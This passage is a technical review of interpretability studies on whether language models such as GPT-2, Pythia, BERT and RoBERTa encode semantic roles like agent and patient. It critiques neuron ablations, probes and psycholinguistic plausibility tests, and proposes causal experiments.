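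This could happen with roles because different sentences almost always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map could identify the sentence from its activations, determine the agent, and store the answer as a separate number. After a swap, the inverse map could produce whatever activation leads to the desired output. The map would then be computing the role itself, just as an oversized probe can. Restricting the map to a rotation reduces this danger, and running the same search on a random-weight model shows how much of it remains.

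### Removing "agent" neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi ran one of the few interventions aimed at semantic roles. In each layer, they selected up to 20 MLP neurons whose activity separated one role from the others. They then set those neurons' weights to zero in each pretrained model, fine-tuned it on the role questions, and scored it only on questions whose answer had that role. The table shows the results for agents.

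| Parameters in the layers | Agent F1 with all neurons | Agent F1 without "agent" neurons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2.9 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| 3.2 million | 13.4 | 11.5 | −1.9 |
| 18.9 million | 12.5 | 14.4 | +1.9 |
| 56.7 million | 9.6 | 24.0 | +14.4 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones, which they take as a sign that larger models organize roles differently. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single training run and the scores before the ablation were very low. The largest model's overall F1 was 5.4, compared with 65.8 in the main fine-tuning experiment, so it had evidently barely learned the task.

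The number of test questions also seems to be small. All the agent scores are close to multiples of 1/104, as expected if there were 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, and 20.8% of them had agents as answers. If so, the four changes amount to 3 fewer correct answers, 2 fewer, 2 more and 15 more. The results for time neurons, which Griffiths and Musolesi describe as consistently important, would amount to a change of one or two answers per model.

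An increase of 15 answers is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, but it may have nothing to do with agents. Removing "manner" neurons from the same model raised its overall F1 by 4.6 points, nearly as much as the 5.8 from removing "agent" neurons. Such a poorly trained model may get a very different score each time it is fine-tuned. The published results for these four models don't include a run with random neurons removed, which would have tested this.

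Fine-tuning after the ablation can also let the remaining neurons compensate for the ablated ones, so a small effect does not show that the original model made little use of the ablated neurons.

The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia are better designed. Griffiths and Musolesi froze each model, trained only the two vectors that pick out an answer, and then removed the neurons without further training. They ran each test with five random seeds and, as a control, also removed randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the change in agent F1, with standard deviations.

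| Model | "Agent" neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

The effect is clear in the smallest model of each family and shrinks to about zero in the largest. It never clearly reverses, although the paper says in one place that the reversal replicates. The effect may shrink partly because the limit of 20 neurons per layer covers a smaller share of a wider layer. Layer width cannot fully explain the pattern, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have equally wide layers and very different results.

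Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention layers and MLPs one at a time, and report that roles become more widely distributed in larger models. The number of these components needed to account for 80% of the total effect on agent answers rises from 2.3 in their smallest model to 21.3 in GPT-2 Medium. But the smallest model has 4 components and GPT-2 Medium has 48, so the share of components needed falls from 58% to 44%. Whether roles are more widely distributed in the larger model therefore depends on whether one uses the number of components or their share of the total.

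Even the clear result for GPT-2 Small does not show whether the model uses these neurons to track agents. The answers came from the two trained vectors, so the experiment shows that the neurons supply information to a probe, directly or through later layers. It did not test the model's next-word predictions. The neurons could reflect subjects or animate nouns instead of agents, as could the probe scores on the same questions.

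### Whether predictions respect roles

A model's predictions can provide evidence that it uses role information, without any probe. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, tested seven versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on sentences from experiments with people. Waitresses serve customers, so "served" is a likely next word after "which customer the waitress" but not after "which waitress the customer". Both nouns come before the verb, so even a left-to-right model has the information it needs to distinguish the two cases.

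They measured the effect at the verb in bits:

effect = log₂ P(verb | plausible context) − log₂ P(verb | implausible context)

If a model gives "served" a probability of 8% in the plausible context and 2% in the implausible one, the effect is 2 bits. A model that ignores roles should have an effect of about zero. Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of change:

| Change | Plausible | Implausible |
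|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served |
| Replace a participant | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired |
| Change the verb form | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring |

All the models were less sensitive to swapped participants than to a replaced one, and GPT-2 Small showed no sensitivity to swaps. People's brain responses show a similar pattern just after they read the verb. But people are also slow to react to the changed verb form, while the models reacted to it most strongly. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on cues from particular words and lack a general process for matching verbs with roles.

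The researchers also trained linear probes on the verb's activations to predict whether the verb was plausible. When the participants were swapped, the probes stayed near chance on GPT-2 Small, reached about 70% on GPT-2 Medium and BERT-large, and did best on RoBERTa-large, where accuracy peaked at about 90% and fell to 70% in the final layers. When the verb form was changed, the probes were almost perfect, but they only had to distinguish "-ed" from "-ing".

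In one of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the verb gave 53% of its attention to the subject and 18% to the object, regardless of which noun filled which role. Lee and colleagues infer that the model can distinguish the participants but doesn't use this information when evaluating the verb. Their inference is plausible, but they chose this head because it attended most to subjects. The subject is also the nearest noun before the verb in these sentences, so the head may follow position alone.

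Earlier behavioural results are mixed. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which models preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher", but showed such preferences only when one participant was animate and the other was not. An older study found that BERT was sensitive to swapping the roles of two people, though less so than human readers. Lee and colleagues tested only models from 2018 or 2019, and they suggest repeating the tests on larger ones, which may well do better.

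### How much causal evidence there is

There is little causal evidence about semantic roles specifically. The ablations in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M show that a trained role probe depends on some neurons. Zhang and McCoy's patching changed which person a model named but did not distinguish agents from subjects. Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps are stronger evidence of use, but they concern links between people and countries, not roles. Lee and colleagues left causal tests of how models compute roles to future work.

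Their sentences would suit such a test if passives were added to separate agents from subjects. A researcher could take a model that is sensitive to swapped participants and erase the agent-patient direction before the model reaches the verb. If the model uses that direction, the effect of swapping "waitress" and "customer" should disappear. The effect of replacing "illustrator" with "readers" should largely remain, because it depends mainly on what the words mean.
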